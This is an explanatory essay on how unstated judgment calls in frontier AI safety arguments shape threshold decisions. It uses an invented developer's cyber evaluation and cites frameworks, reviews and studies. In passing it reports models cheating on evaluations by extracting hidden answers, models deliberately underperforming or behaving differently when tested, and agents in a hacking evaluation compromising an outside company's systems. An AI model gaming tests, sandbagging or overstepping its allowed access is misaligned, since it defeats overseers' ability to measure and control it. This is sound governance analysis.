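# Unrecorded judgment calls in AI safety arguments

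## Safety arguments for AI models, and what an unrecorded judgment is

Before an AI company releases a powerful new model, it usually publishes its reasons for thinking that the model is safe enough to release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all do this for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. They are mainly concerned with severe harms: help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that act against the people in charge of them or speed up AI research beyond anyone's ability to supervise it. The companies' reasons rest on test results and on choices that test results cannot settle, such as which dangers to test for and how much danger is too much. The companies explain some of these choices in the published documents and leave others out entirely.

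Most of the large developers work from a safety framework, a published policy on how the company assesses and responds to severe risks. They promised to have one under the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, and laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly require it, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). The paper also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which reviewed twelve published policies in 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such commitments if-then commitments, because the developer must respond in a set way if a model reaches the threshold.

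### From a test to a decision

A safety argument starts with an evaluation. Staff, sometimes joined by outside testers, give the model tasks that bear on a danger, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and count how many it completes. The score depends partly on elicitation, the effort made to draw out the model's full ability through better prompts, more tools or more time. The score is also only a proxy, a measurable substitute for the real concern, because nobody can test directly whether a model would help a gang shut down a power grid. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy written for a hypothetical developer and based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, notes that benchmark scores have no clear mapping to real-world harm. Developers publish their results in a system card, a document released with the model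 that reports its evaluations and safeguards.

Next the developer compares the result with the threshold. METR's example threshold for cyberattacks stands in for the worry that a model could carry out damaging attacks on its own, for no more than it would cost to hire human experts. A model reaches the threshold if it solves, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. If the model falls short, the developer can argue that it is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing, which is called an inability argument.

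If the model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards. For cyberattacks, METR's example calls for identity checks on customers who want the advanced capabilities, monitoring for criminal use, filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and enough security to stop most attackers from stealing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Testers then try to break the safeguards (red-teaming).

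Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are counted. METR recommends that the developer add a safety margin at this point, in case the tests understated the model's abilities, later improvements increase them, or someone gets around the safeguards. The developer then decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer holds the model back, adds safeguards and assesses the risk again.

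A risk report is a developer's periodic document that argues for an overall level of risk across its models. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, and a system card with each release. The risk report also covers models that the company runs only internally, and it assesses safeguards together with capabilities. Anthropic expresses residual risk as a risk rating, a verbal grade such as "very low" or "low". In Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the ratings ranged from "very low" for automated research and development to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for novel chemical and biological weapons.

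A model can cross a threshold while the risk it poses stays low. METR described a possible case in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an external review, which is an assessment of a developer's safety argument by people who do not work for the developer. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

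The last step is approval. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, in-house experts draft the risk report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the models. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is necessary only when the case relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risk that other developers' systems already pose. The officer's listed duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The company can also decide to withhold models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on November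 30 that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace.

A safety case can cover this whole route in one document. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into four parts: the scope within which the argument holds, the objectives a system must meet to be safe enough, the arguments, and the evidence. The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and it then goes to the decision-maker, perhaps a board or a regulator. The system counts as unsafe until the argument succeeds. Unlike a framework, which covers all of a company's frontier models, a safety case covers one system. It must also justify the framework by explaining why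 a model below the threshold is safe enough to deploy.

### Judgment calls, measurements, errors and lies

A judgment call is a choice that affects a safety conclusion and that the evidence alone does not settle. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at solving half of 40 hacking challenges. Its model solves 17 and runs out of time on six others. If the team counts those six as failures, the model scores 17 out of 40, or 42.5 percent, and is below the threshold. If the team excludes them as incomplete, the model scores 17 out of 34, or exactly half, and reaches the threshold. The team could also rerun the six with more time, which might produce a different score.

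The 17 solved challenges and the six time-outs are measurements, because another team with the same logs would get the same counts. An error is a departure from what the team meant to do or report, such as a spreadsheet that omits two of the solved challenges. Once someone points it out, everyone agrees on the correction. A lie is a statement its author believes to be false, such as a claim in the system card that no run timed out. Counting the time-outs as failures is a judgment rather than any of these, because competent, honest people could disagree about it even after checking the logs.

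Anthropic has changed the same rating once to fix an error and once because its judgment had changed. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The summary had mistakenly rated alignment risk, roughly the risk that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, as "low", while the body of the card rated it "very low". In the card for the later Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic explained both changes in notes, without which a reader could not have told the correction from the change in judgment.

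Some of the largest judgment calls concern how much risk to accept. In a purely illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues set the limit at a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. METR's drafters give a ten percent yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure as one example of a tolerance. The two figures are not directly comparable because the harms differ, but no evaluation could have produced either of them. Interpreting the wording of a threshold requires smaller judgment calls. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), company thresholds often leave open whether the attacker using the model is a novice or an expert, and a tester has to make an assumption about the attacker's skill before the test can be very informative.

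A team under pressure to release a model may choose the way of counting that keeps the model under the threshold, without writing anything false. An outsider who sees only the score cannot tell whether the team chose that method for convenience or after thinking hard about time limits.

### Four grades of recording

A judgment call is unrecorded if the document that relies on it does not show that the call was made, what the alternatives were, why one was chosen, or who chose it. A call can therefore be recorded more or less fully, and the six time-outs can illustrate four levels of recording.

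At best, the developer states the judgment, the reasons for it and the alternatives. The system card would report that six runs timed out, that the head of evaluations counted them as failures because a real attacker also has limited time and money, and that leaving them out would have put the model at the threshold. A reader who rejects that reason then knows how the result would change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August partly does this by breaking the argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, one of which is "Threat modeling is sufficient". A critic who disagrees with the choice of which threats to count can therefore dispute that specific claim.

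A developer may also state the judgment without giving reasons. If the card has only the line "We count timed-out runs as failures", the reader knows the developer made a choice but has to guess why and whether it mattered. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a graded review of published policies, gave one framework 50 percent on a criterion about stating assumptions. The developer had acknowledged that its safety cases need many assumptions but referred readers to other work for the detail instead of spelling them out.

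Readers can recover some judgments only by comparing documents. Suppose the new card gives 17 out of 40 and does not mention time-outs, while the card for the previous model gave its score out of completed runs only. A reader who compares the two can infer that the basis of the score has changed, a choice that neither card mentions. Such comparisons can fail. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that its models lacked the ability to scheme, which means to pursue hidden aims while deceiving their overseers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers read that case against the company's framework and the model card (Google's name for a system card) for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but still could not tell whether the company had used the case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or had meant it as a piece of research.

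Finally, a judgment may be invisible to any outside reader. In this case, the card reports only that the model scored below the threshold, the time-outs are recorded in an internal log, and no published document shows that anyone made a choice. Nobody can cite a real example from public documents alone. Outsiders learn of such judgments when an employee talks about them or when a company opens its private records, as Anthropic did for METR's review of the August report. A redaction is less opaque because Anthropic has committed to disclosing that each one exists, so the reader at least knows that something was removed.

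### Why a sound judgment still needs a record

An unrecorded judgment may be a good one. Counting the time-outs as failures could well be right, but without a record nobody else can test that judgment. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* made a similar complaint about Anthropic's February report. The reviewers did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low, which is a different complaint from calling the conclusion false.

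An unrecorded judgment can also change without anyone noticing. Say the invented developer used to discard time-outs, and its old model scored 17 out of 34. New staff count time-outs as failures, and the next model scores 20 out of 40. Both cards show 50 percent, although the new model solved three more challenges. Readers will miss this progress in hacking, and the developer may too if the people who set the earlier rule have left.

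Recording judgment calls also helps developers learn from mistakes. Suppose that, months after release, criminals use a model for a break-in that takes it far longer than the test allowed. If the developer recorded its reasoning about attackers' time and money, it can find the error and look for other tests that depend on the same reasoning. Without that record, it knows that the model it called safe was not, but has to reconstruct why it made that judgment.

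Recording a judgment does not make it right, though. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cautions that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. Even a carefully documented list of threats can omit an important one.

People who accept that judgment calls are unavoidable disagree about who should make them and how. Some would leave them to the developer, case by case. Others would bind the developer with rules fixed in advance, as Anthropic did in its first policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Others want the developer to write out every inference with its defeaters (stated reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them), and still others want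 people outside the company to decide what risk is acceptable.

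## Where judgments enter: one safety argument taken step by step

Counting six time-outs as failures is one judgment call in one test. A complete safety argument contains many more, which are easiest to see in an inability argument because it has the fewest parts. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives the standard structure. A red team works out how someone could cause a catastrophe with the model, then designs proxy tasks that the model would need to be able to do to help with any of those plans. The model fails the tasks, even after fine-tuning (extra training on tasks of the same kind), and the developer shows that fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability being tested. The developer must also show that the model will keep failing for as long as it is in use.

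In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked out this structure for cyberattacks. They thought developers' evaluations already relied on an unstated safety argument, and tried to spell it out as a diagram of claims, evidence and defeaters. Their template makes many of the choices explicit and leaves others to whoever fills it in.

### An invented argument

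Suppose that a company called Alder wants to release a new model. Alder is invented, and every figure about it is illustrative. Its staff reason as follows:

1. The cyber threat that matters is an untrained person who uses the model to attack a water company or a power grid.
2. Hacking challenges are a fair stand-in for such an attack.
3. These 50 challenges cover the necessary skills.
4. Two million tokens (chunks of text, each a little shorter than a word) are enough for the model to show what it can do on each challenge.
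5. Each challenge gets one attempt, and anything unsolved is a failure. The model solves 27 of 50, or 54 percent.
6. The pass mark is 60 percent, so the model is below the threshold.
7. In a small trial, six of ten volunteers completed a practice attack with the model's help and two of ten without it. The trial is too small to outweigh the test.
8. Filters on the released model would stop many attackers anyway.
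9. The cyber risk is therefore low.
10. This conclusion holds for 12 months.
11. The challenges and the volunteer trial stay out of the system card for security reasons.

The card's only sentence on the subject reports that the model scored 54 percent on the cyber evaluation, below the 60 percent threshold, and that the risk is low. Everything in the list except the raw counts is a judgment call, and a reader of the card can see almost none of these judgments.

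### Threats, proxies and tasks

Alder considered one kind of attacker. Goemans and colleagues define a threat as a combination of an attacker, a method and a target, and they advise developers to test at least the "easiest" combinations, which demand the least skill. They reason that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to be a concern for the others. This saves a great deal of testing, but a model that is useless to a beginner could still save an expert weeks of work. The template requires the author to justify the list of threats, for instance with outside experts' work, and includes the defeater that governments may keep some methods of attack secret. A reader can look for omissions by comparing the card with the company's own framework and with other developers' lists. Alder could fairly have added a second threat, such as one from a criminal gang with some training, and tested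 for it separately.

Nobody can list attacks of a kind that has never happened, so for these the template relies on monitoring after release and on plans to revise the safety case and withdraw the model. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a critique from safety engineering, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that the template offers evidence for its claim about novel attacks but no argument connecting the two. Their objection also applies to many system cards, where a reader may learn that monitoring exists but not why anyone expects it to work in time. Goemans and colleagues themselves concede that harm could come faster than the monitors can respond.

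The next judgment is the choice of proxy. Hacking challenges are popular because a computer can mark them by checking whether the solver found a hidden string of characters. But how able a model looks depends heavily on the kind of task. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) reported that time horizons for visual computer-use tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, partly because models process images poorly. A hacking challenge may therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is if attacking a water company means operating control software through its screens. Short challenges may miss what the model can do if the hard part is planning over several days. The card should explain how the proxy relates to the threat. If it doesn't, the developer has chosen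 the proxy without recording why. A reasonable alternative would be for Alder to test whether the model can attack a practice network from start to finish.

Goemans and colleagues want expert opinion or experiments to support the proxy. They then openly assume, without evidence, that a proxy is adequate if its tasks and pass mark are adequate.

Alder also had to choose 50 challenges from the hundreds available. The 60 percent threshold required the model to solve 30, and it fell three short. The model would have reached the threshold if Alder had swapped three of the challenges it failed for three it could solve. One of the template's defeaters is that evaluators may have an incentive to pick tasks the model does badly on, because the company wants to release the model.

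Task selection can matter a good deal even without such an incentive. In March METR (2026) recalculated its time horizons without the roughly 15 percent of tasks whose text is public. Most models' time horizons changed by 5 to 10 percent, but Claude Opus 4.6's dropped from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the smaller set left out a few research-engineering tasks that it had done very well. METR considered the smaller set a reasonable choice too. Readers of Alder's card could check whether the suite differs from the one in the previous card and whether the company settled on it before the model attempted any of the tasks. Alder could also have drawn its 50 challenges at random from a larger pool.

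### Elicitation

Alder gave its model two million tokens per challenge, and whether that was enough depends on the test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far larger token budgets than usual on seven benchmarks. Most of these researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. On a set of advanced mathematics problems, raising the budget from one million tokens to ten million raised scores by 11.7 percentage points on average, although the set had only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. On a software benchmark, going from 16 million tokens to 30 million added 0.3 points. On the hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million.

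A developer that has tried only one budget cannot tell which of these situations it is in. According to AISI, models solved about 8 percent of its narrow cyber tasks only when they had ten million tokens or more. Eight percent of Alder's 50 challenges is four. If the model could solve four more with a larger budget, its score would rise to 31, or 62 percent, and cross the threshold.

Settings that sound like technical details can have effects of the same size. In *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities, the model GLM-5.1 passed 25.0 percent of trials at low reasoning effort, 28.3 percent at medium and 38.3 percent at high. Each setting had 60 trials, so the gap between low and high is eight successes. But when the model got no feedback on its attempts, it did slightly worse at medium effort than at low.

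Goemans and colleagues say the right amount of elicitation depends on the attacker. Light effort may be enough for a beginner, while a test meant to cover a hostile state needs the best methods known. The developer still has to decide what resources each attacker has. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that one company's policy linked elicitation to attackers' resources without specifying them. The template also assumes, again without evidence, that there are only two important ways to underestimate a model: the testers do not try hard enough, or the model deliberately underperforms.

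Testers can disclose the token budget in one line. AISI states its budget of 2.5 million tokens in the caption of a chart of models' cyber abilities. If a card has no such line, readers cannot tell how hard the testers tried. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets, which would also show whether the model's score was still rising when the testers stopped.

A model can also score low because the test is bad at detecting the ability. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends a positive control, in which the tester runs the same procedure on a model known to have the ability. Suppose Alder did this with an older model that had carried out real intrusions, and that model solved 29 of the 50 challenges. The older model would also be below the threshold, so the new model's score of 27 would be poor evidence that it is harmless. Even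 if the test does detect the older model's ability, it may miss the new model's if the new model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently.

### Scoring and exclusions

Alder allowed one attempt per challenge. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026), a benchmark in which models reverse-engineer software, shows why that rule matters. GPT-6 Astra, at its highest effort setting, had four attempts at each of 262 tasks. It solved 191 tasks on all four attempts, 33 on three, 23 on two and 13 on one, and it never solved the other two. Its success rate is therefore 99 percent if one success in four is enough, 88 percent on an average single attempt, and 73 percent if it must succeed every time. A developer could defend any of the three figures. An attacker who can retry freely needs only one success, while one who sets off an alarm by failing may get only one chance.

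Suppose next that an Alder engineer goes through the 23 failures and finds that six challenges were faulty, perhaps because the target server never started. Without them the score is 27 out of 44, or 61 percent, and the model crosses the threshold. Excluding only five would bring the score to exactly 60 percent. It is reasonable to exclude faulty tasks, since nobody can solve them.

But the engineer checked only the failures. Suppose a colleague checks the successes and finds three challenges in which the answer was in an open file. If Alder excludes those as well, the score is 24 out of 41, or 59 percent, and the model is below the threshold again. Repairing the nine challenges and running them again would be fairer than any of these calculations. If there is no time for that, Alder should at least apply the same rule for faulty challenges to successes and failures, preferably a rule it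 wrote before seeing the results. A reader's best clue that challenges have been excluded is a change in the denominator, such as 50 challenges in one document and 44 in another.

Sometimes the scoring rule matters more than any other part of a measurement. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, well beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. METR published all three figures and said it did not consider any of them a robust measurement.

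### The pass mark

Goemans and colleagues want a mark like Alder's 60 percent to separate one level of attacker from the next. Testers would have to find out how well a complete beginner and a "cybersecurity apprentice" do on the same challenges with only an internet search to help them. If apprentices average 60 percent, reaching Alder's mark means that the model can bring a beginner up to apprentice level. If Alder chose 60 because it is a round number, nobody can tell from a score of 54 how useful the model would be. Even good human baselines are approximate, since paid volunteers may not be as determined as criminals. A reader should look for the human scores behind the mark, and if there are none, Alder could fairly replace it with a mark that has them.

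Alder also left out a safety margin. With a ten-point margin, it would treat the model as having crossed at 50 percent, so 54 percent would count. With a five-point margin, the cutoff would be 55 percent, and 54 percent would not count. The outcome therefore depends on the size of the margin, which the test results do not determine.

Chance also makes the result uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for 27 out of 50, by the Wilson method, runs from about 40 to 67 percent, and the pass mark is well inside it. A model with a true success rate of exactly 60 percent would score 27 or lower almost one time in four. Removing the six faulty challenges does not remove this uncertainty, because the interval for 27 out of 44 runs from 47 to 74 percent. These calculations treat the challenges as independent draws from a larger pool, so the real uncertainty is greater if ten of them depend on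 the same trick.

Alder therefore has to decide whether to treat the model as safe when the result is unclear. By comparing only the two percentages, it has assumed the model is safe unless the score shows otherwise. It could instead require the whole interval to lie below 60 percent, which would mean the model could solve at most 23 challenges. That rule fits better with the principle that a system is unsafe until the argument for its safety succeeds. Readers can work out the interval themselves if the card gives the number of tasks, but Alder's card gives only the percentage.

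### Conflicting evidence and safeguards

The volunteer trial pointed the opposite way from the test. Six successes out of ten against two is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour about one time in twelve. Alder could reasonably give the trial little weight. It could also have taken the result as a warning and run a larger trial before release. Because the card does not mention the trial, nobody outside Alder can ask why it did not.

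METR had to weigh evidence in a similar way in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. After deciding that its own measurement was unreliable, it turned to other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and to the long-run trend in AI abilities. It concluded from these that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. METR wrote this inference down, so a critic who disagrees with it knows that the conclusion depends on the trend and on figures from the developer.

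The evaluators' expectations also affect how they weigh the evidence. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) discloses that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and that this could influence both the study's design and the team's reading of the results. The researchers do not believe there is an unbiased way to run such evaluations. Benchmarks with clear success criteria leave less to the evaluator's discretion, but they limit the questions researchers can study.

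Alder then brought in its filters. An inability argument is supposed to hold even without safeguards, so strictly the filters don't belong in it. Mixing the two makes the argument hard to challenge, because Alder can answer criticism of either the score or the filters by pointing to the other. Even filters that stop 90 percent of harmful requests may not stop someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of getting through, someone who tries ten times has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A phrase such as "in light of our safeguards" in a passage about what a model can do is a sign that a developer has combined the two arguments. Alder could give one risk assessment without the filters and one with them, along with the test results for the filters.

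### From "threshold not crossed" to "risk is low"

The score and the pass mark, even if everyone accepted them, would show only that the model lacks a certain level of ability. Risk also depends on how many people would misuse the model and how much damage they would do. Suppose the model raises an untrained attacker's chance of success from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. With the same hacking score, this would add one successful attack per decade if there were 100 attempts a year, and 100 successful attacks a year if there were 100,000.

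Buhl and colleagues require a safety case to justify the step from ability to risk, but Goemans and colleagues do so only in part. They leave the acceptable level of risk out of their template because they consider it a question of values that also depends on AI's benefits, and they assume that someone else has already set it. They also state the limit on risk in words, because a number would imply more precision than current methods have. Their template does require support for a claim that developers could easily skip, that several risks, each acceptable alone, remain acceptable when added together.

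Feakins and colleagues have a broader objection. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that test flights are only one part of the case for its safety. In AI safety cases, the argument is mostly that a finished model is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it. On their view, Alder should also explain what it did in training to keep the model from becoming good at attacking infrastructure.

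A reader can detect the jump by looking for reasoning that connects the score to the word "low". Alder gives none in its card and simply joins the two with "and". A weaker but fair claim would be that the model is below the threshold and that Alder has not estimated how many people would try to misuse it.

### Expiry and redaction

Alder's conclusion is meant to hold for 12 months. In that time customers will write better prompts and build better tools, and Alder may train the model further. If these changes add one percentage point a month, the model will reach 60 percent after six months. In the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of expected gains from prompting and tools, plus some additional training, and must write a new case once the model has used up that allowance. This limit is fairer than a date alone because it depends on how much the model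 has changed.

A model can also change while keeping the same name. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and McFadyen and colleagues note that the later one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. A card should therefore identify the exact version tested and state what would trigger a new test. Without these details, readers cannot tell whether the result still applies.

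Finally, Alder chose what to leave out. It has good reason to keep the challenges secret, since published ones can end up in the training data of later models and might help attackers. That reason hardly applies to the result of the volunteer trial alone, which is the evidence against Alder's conclusion. The company could have published the result without the method, or at least disclosed that it had removed a study.

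Outside evaluations involve this choice too. METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR understood the review to cover only confidential information and changed no conclusions because of it. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Without that note, readers could not have known that OpenAI had this power.

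### Twenty-nine teams and one football dataset

Alder's staff could have made every one of these choices honestly. Statisticians call this freedom to choose among defensible analyses "analytic flexibility". In the best-known demonstration, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (*Many Analysts, One Data Set*, 2018) recruited 29 teams, with 61 analysts in all, to test whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Every team had the same records, which covered 3,147 referees and 2,053 players from the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain.

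The teams first worked alone. They then read and commented on one another's methods, without seeing the results, and could revise their own before submitting a final analysis. Their estimates still ranged from an odds ratio of 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, although this exchange should have brought them closer together. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.31 means that the odds of a red card were 31 percent higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest-skinned. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, the other factors that an analyst holds constant.

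Teams with more statistical expertise disagreed about as much as the others, and the analyses that colleagues rated highly varied about as much as the rest, so incompetence does not explain the spread. The teams also did not simply find what they had expected, since their initial beliefs had no significant relationship to their final estimates.

The full range of estimates exaggerates the disagreement somewhat, because the two highest were very imprecise and the other 27 lay between 0.89 and 1.71. The question was also open to interpretation. Three teams controlled only for the number of games, which is close to comparing raw red-card rates. Others also adjusted for a player's position, height or league, and so came closer to asking whether referees treat similar players alike. Some teams were therefore answering different questions, which can also happen when two evaluators read a vaguely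 worded capability threshold.

The same thing happens outside football. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes how 73 teams tested one hypothesis about social policy and disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative. When 164 teams tested hypotheses about financial markets, the differences between teams were about as large as the statistical uncertainty within any one team's analysis. A more precise question still leaves some choices to the analyst. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), the researchers told AI agents exactly which quantity to estimate, and the agents still chose different control variables and statistical methods.

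Readers are bad at noticing these judgment calls in a finished report. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents different personas and had them analyse the same data. The agents often reached opposite conclusions that matched their personas' beliefs. Yet 86 percent of their reports passed a methodological review by other AI systems, and 78 percent passed with a majority of independent human experts. So an expert who found nothing wrong with Alder's system card would have learned little about whether another honest team would reach the same result.

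### How far the comparison holds

Alder's choices multiply, as the analysts' did. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists things a researcher can vary, including prompts, model versions, retries, ways of extracting an answer and measures of success. Each choice can combine with all the others, so with only two reasonable options at each of five steps, Alder would have 32 ways to produce its score.

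Most of those versions would agree if the model were far from the threshold. If it had solved five challenges instead of 27, excluding the six faulty ones would have raised its score from 10 percent to 11, too little to matter. Similarly, when METR recalculated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 in March, fitting different reasonable curves changed it by a factor of about 1.5, but most of the alternatives METR tried stayed inside the very wide confidence intervals it had already published. METR thought that the choice of tasks added more uncertainty than the analysis did. Analytic flexibility is therefore much more dangerous when a model is close to a threshold.

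Developers can also collect more data, whereas the football analysts could not make the players play more matches. Alder could replace some of its judgment calls with measurements by repairing its faulty challenges, raising the token budget or recruiting more volunteers. It would still have to make others, such as which attackers to consider and how much risk to accept.

In another respect, the comparison is too favourable to developers. The football teams had little to gain from any particular answer, and they knew that the other teams would see their work. Their choices scattered the results in both directions. If pressure to release a model influences a company's choices, even if nobody realises it, the company's errors will mostly be in the same direction.

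The AI evaluations described here varied only one or two choices at a time, so they do not show how far independent teams would disagree about a whole safety argument. A closer parallel to the football study would be to give many teams the same model, framework and logs, and ask each team whether the model had crossed the threshold. Requiring the teams to commit to their methods in advance would stop them from choosing a method for its result, but it would not make them agree. Silberzahn and colleagues pointed out that the 29 teams could have registered their plans before seeing the data and still produced the same spread of results.

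## Should developers decide case by case or follow rules fixed in advance?

A safety framework could bind a developer as a registered plan binds an analyst, by fixing the test, the pass mark and the consequence before the company has a model to test. In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI both published policies built on this idea. Anthropic has since dropped much of it and now judges each model on the evidence available at the time, while OpenAI combines fixed thresholds with considerable discretion. Some of their critics want the rules to be binding again.

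### The argument for discretion

The best evidence against fixed rules comes from Anthropic's early ones. Its 2023 policy required testers to use 1 percent of compute for elicitation, keep a sixfold buffer between a model and the next threshold, and reassess a model after three months of improvements. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the first two figures with general requirements and lengthened the interval to six months. The shorter interval had pushed teams to test often but less thoroughly, and Anthropic concluded that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how big the buffer should be.

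The same revision removed an automatic trigger. The 2023 policy required stricter safeguards for a model that could copy itself and keep itself running without human help ("autonomous replication and adaptation"). Anthropic had chosen this ability partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It later decided that the ability, at the level first considered, should lead to further testing rather than stricter safeguards. If Anthropic was right, a company that followed the old rule to the letter would have spent its effort on safeguards that weren't needed.

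In version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It asks for a strong argument that the risk is low but does not specify the argument's form. Tests chosen long in advance may miss a new danger, or may signal danger when a model is still well short of the real concern. Anthropic also found that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand.

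Competition is another reason for flexibility. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It therefore commits to delaying its most capable models in only two situations: when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, or when it has strong evidence that all its competitors can already make a good case for the safety of theirs and it cannot yet match them. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either applies.

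Rules can also fail to cover the danger that actually arises. In the summer of 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI hacking evaluation compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties halts in development to a model's level of ability, not to incidents like this one. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks anyway. It explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now needed a broader approach than its current framework.

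Defenders of discretion want the developer to publish its reasoning rather than ask for blind trust. Readers can learn more from that reasoning than from a pass or a fail. Anthropic concedes that this approach has a drawback, since companies may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment. It thinks third parties should eventually judge whether developers' arguments are adequate.

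### The argument for commitments

A developer making an if-then commitment chooses a trigger and a response before anyone knows which model will set off the trigger or how much the delay will cost. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away doesn't expect to have to act on the commitment soon, so they can agree to it as easily as someone who expects dangerous AI next year. The commitment also helps protect a company from later reasoning its way out of the response.

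Suppose that Alder, the invented company with a pass mark of 60 percent, promises to hold back any model that reaches the mark. Its next model solves 30 of 50 challenges, exactly 60 percent, in the week that a rival launches. An engineer reviewing the results notices that one solved challenge relies on outdated software. Without that challenge, the score is 29 out of 49, or 59 percent, and Alder can release the model. The engineer is right about the challenge, but nobody would have looked for outdated software if the model had solved only 29 of the 50. A company can reason correctly at every step and still end up favouring release, because it examines unwelcome results more closely.

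In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) says developers should honour a threshold even when they believe a particular crossing should not count, because that is the purpose of a commitment. He expects companies in a hurry to rationalise. He still takes their frameworks seriously, but no longer literally. He expects a company to move or find a way to ignore a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat a plainly dangerous model as though it had crossed the threshold even if it hasn't.

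Mowshowitz wants companies to be able to relax their rules, because otherwise nobody could risk writing a strict one. But he thinks they should need much better reasons to do so than they need now, especially when a model is waiting for release. He also thinks they should accept real disadvantages from following a rule that has come to look foolish to them.

He grants that Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made what seem like good decisions about what to release and when. If so, discretion has worked up to now, and the argument for rules is mostly about what will happen under greater pressure. Honouring a bad rule can also do harm beyond the delay, because a company that visibly wastes months on a harmless model may persuade its competitors never to promise anything specific.

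### What the thresholds leave open

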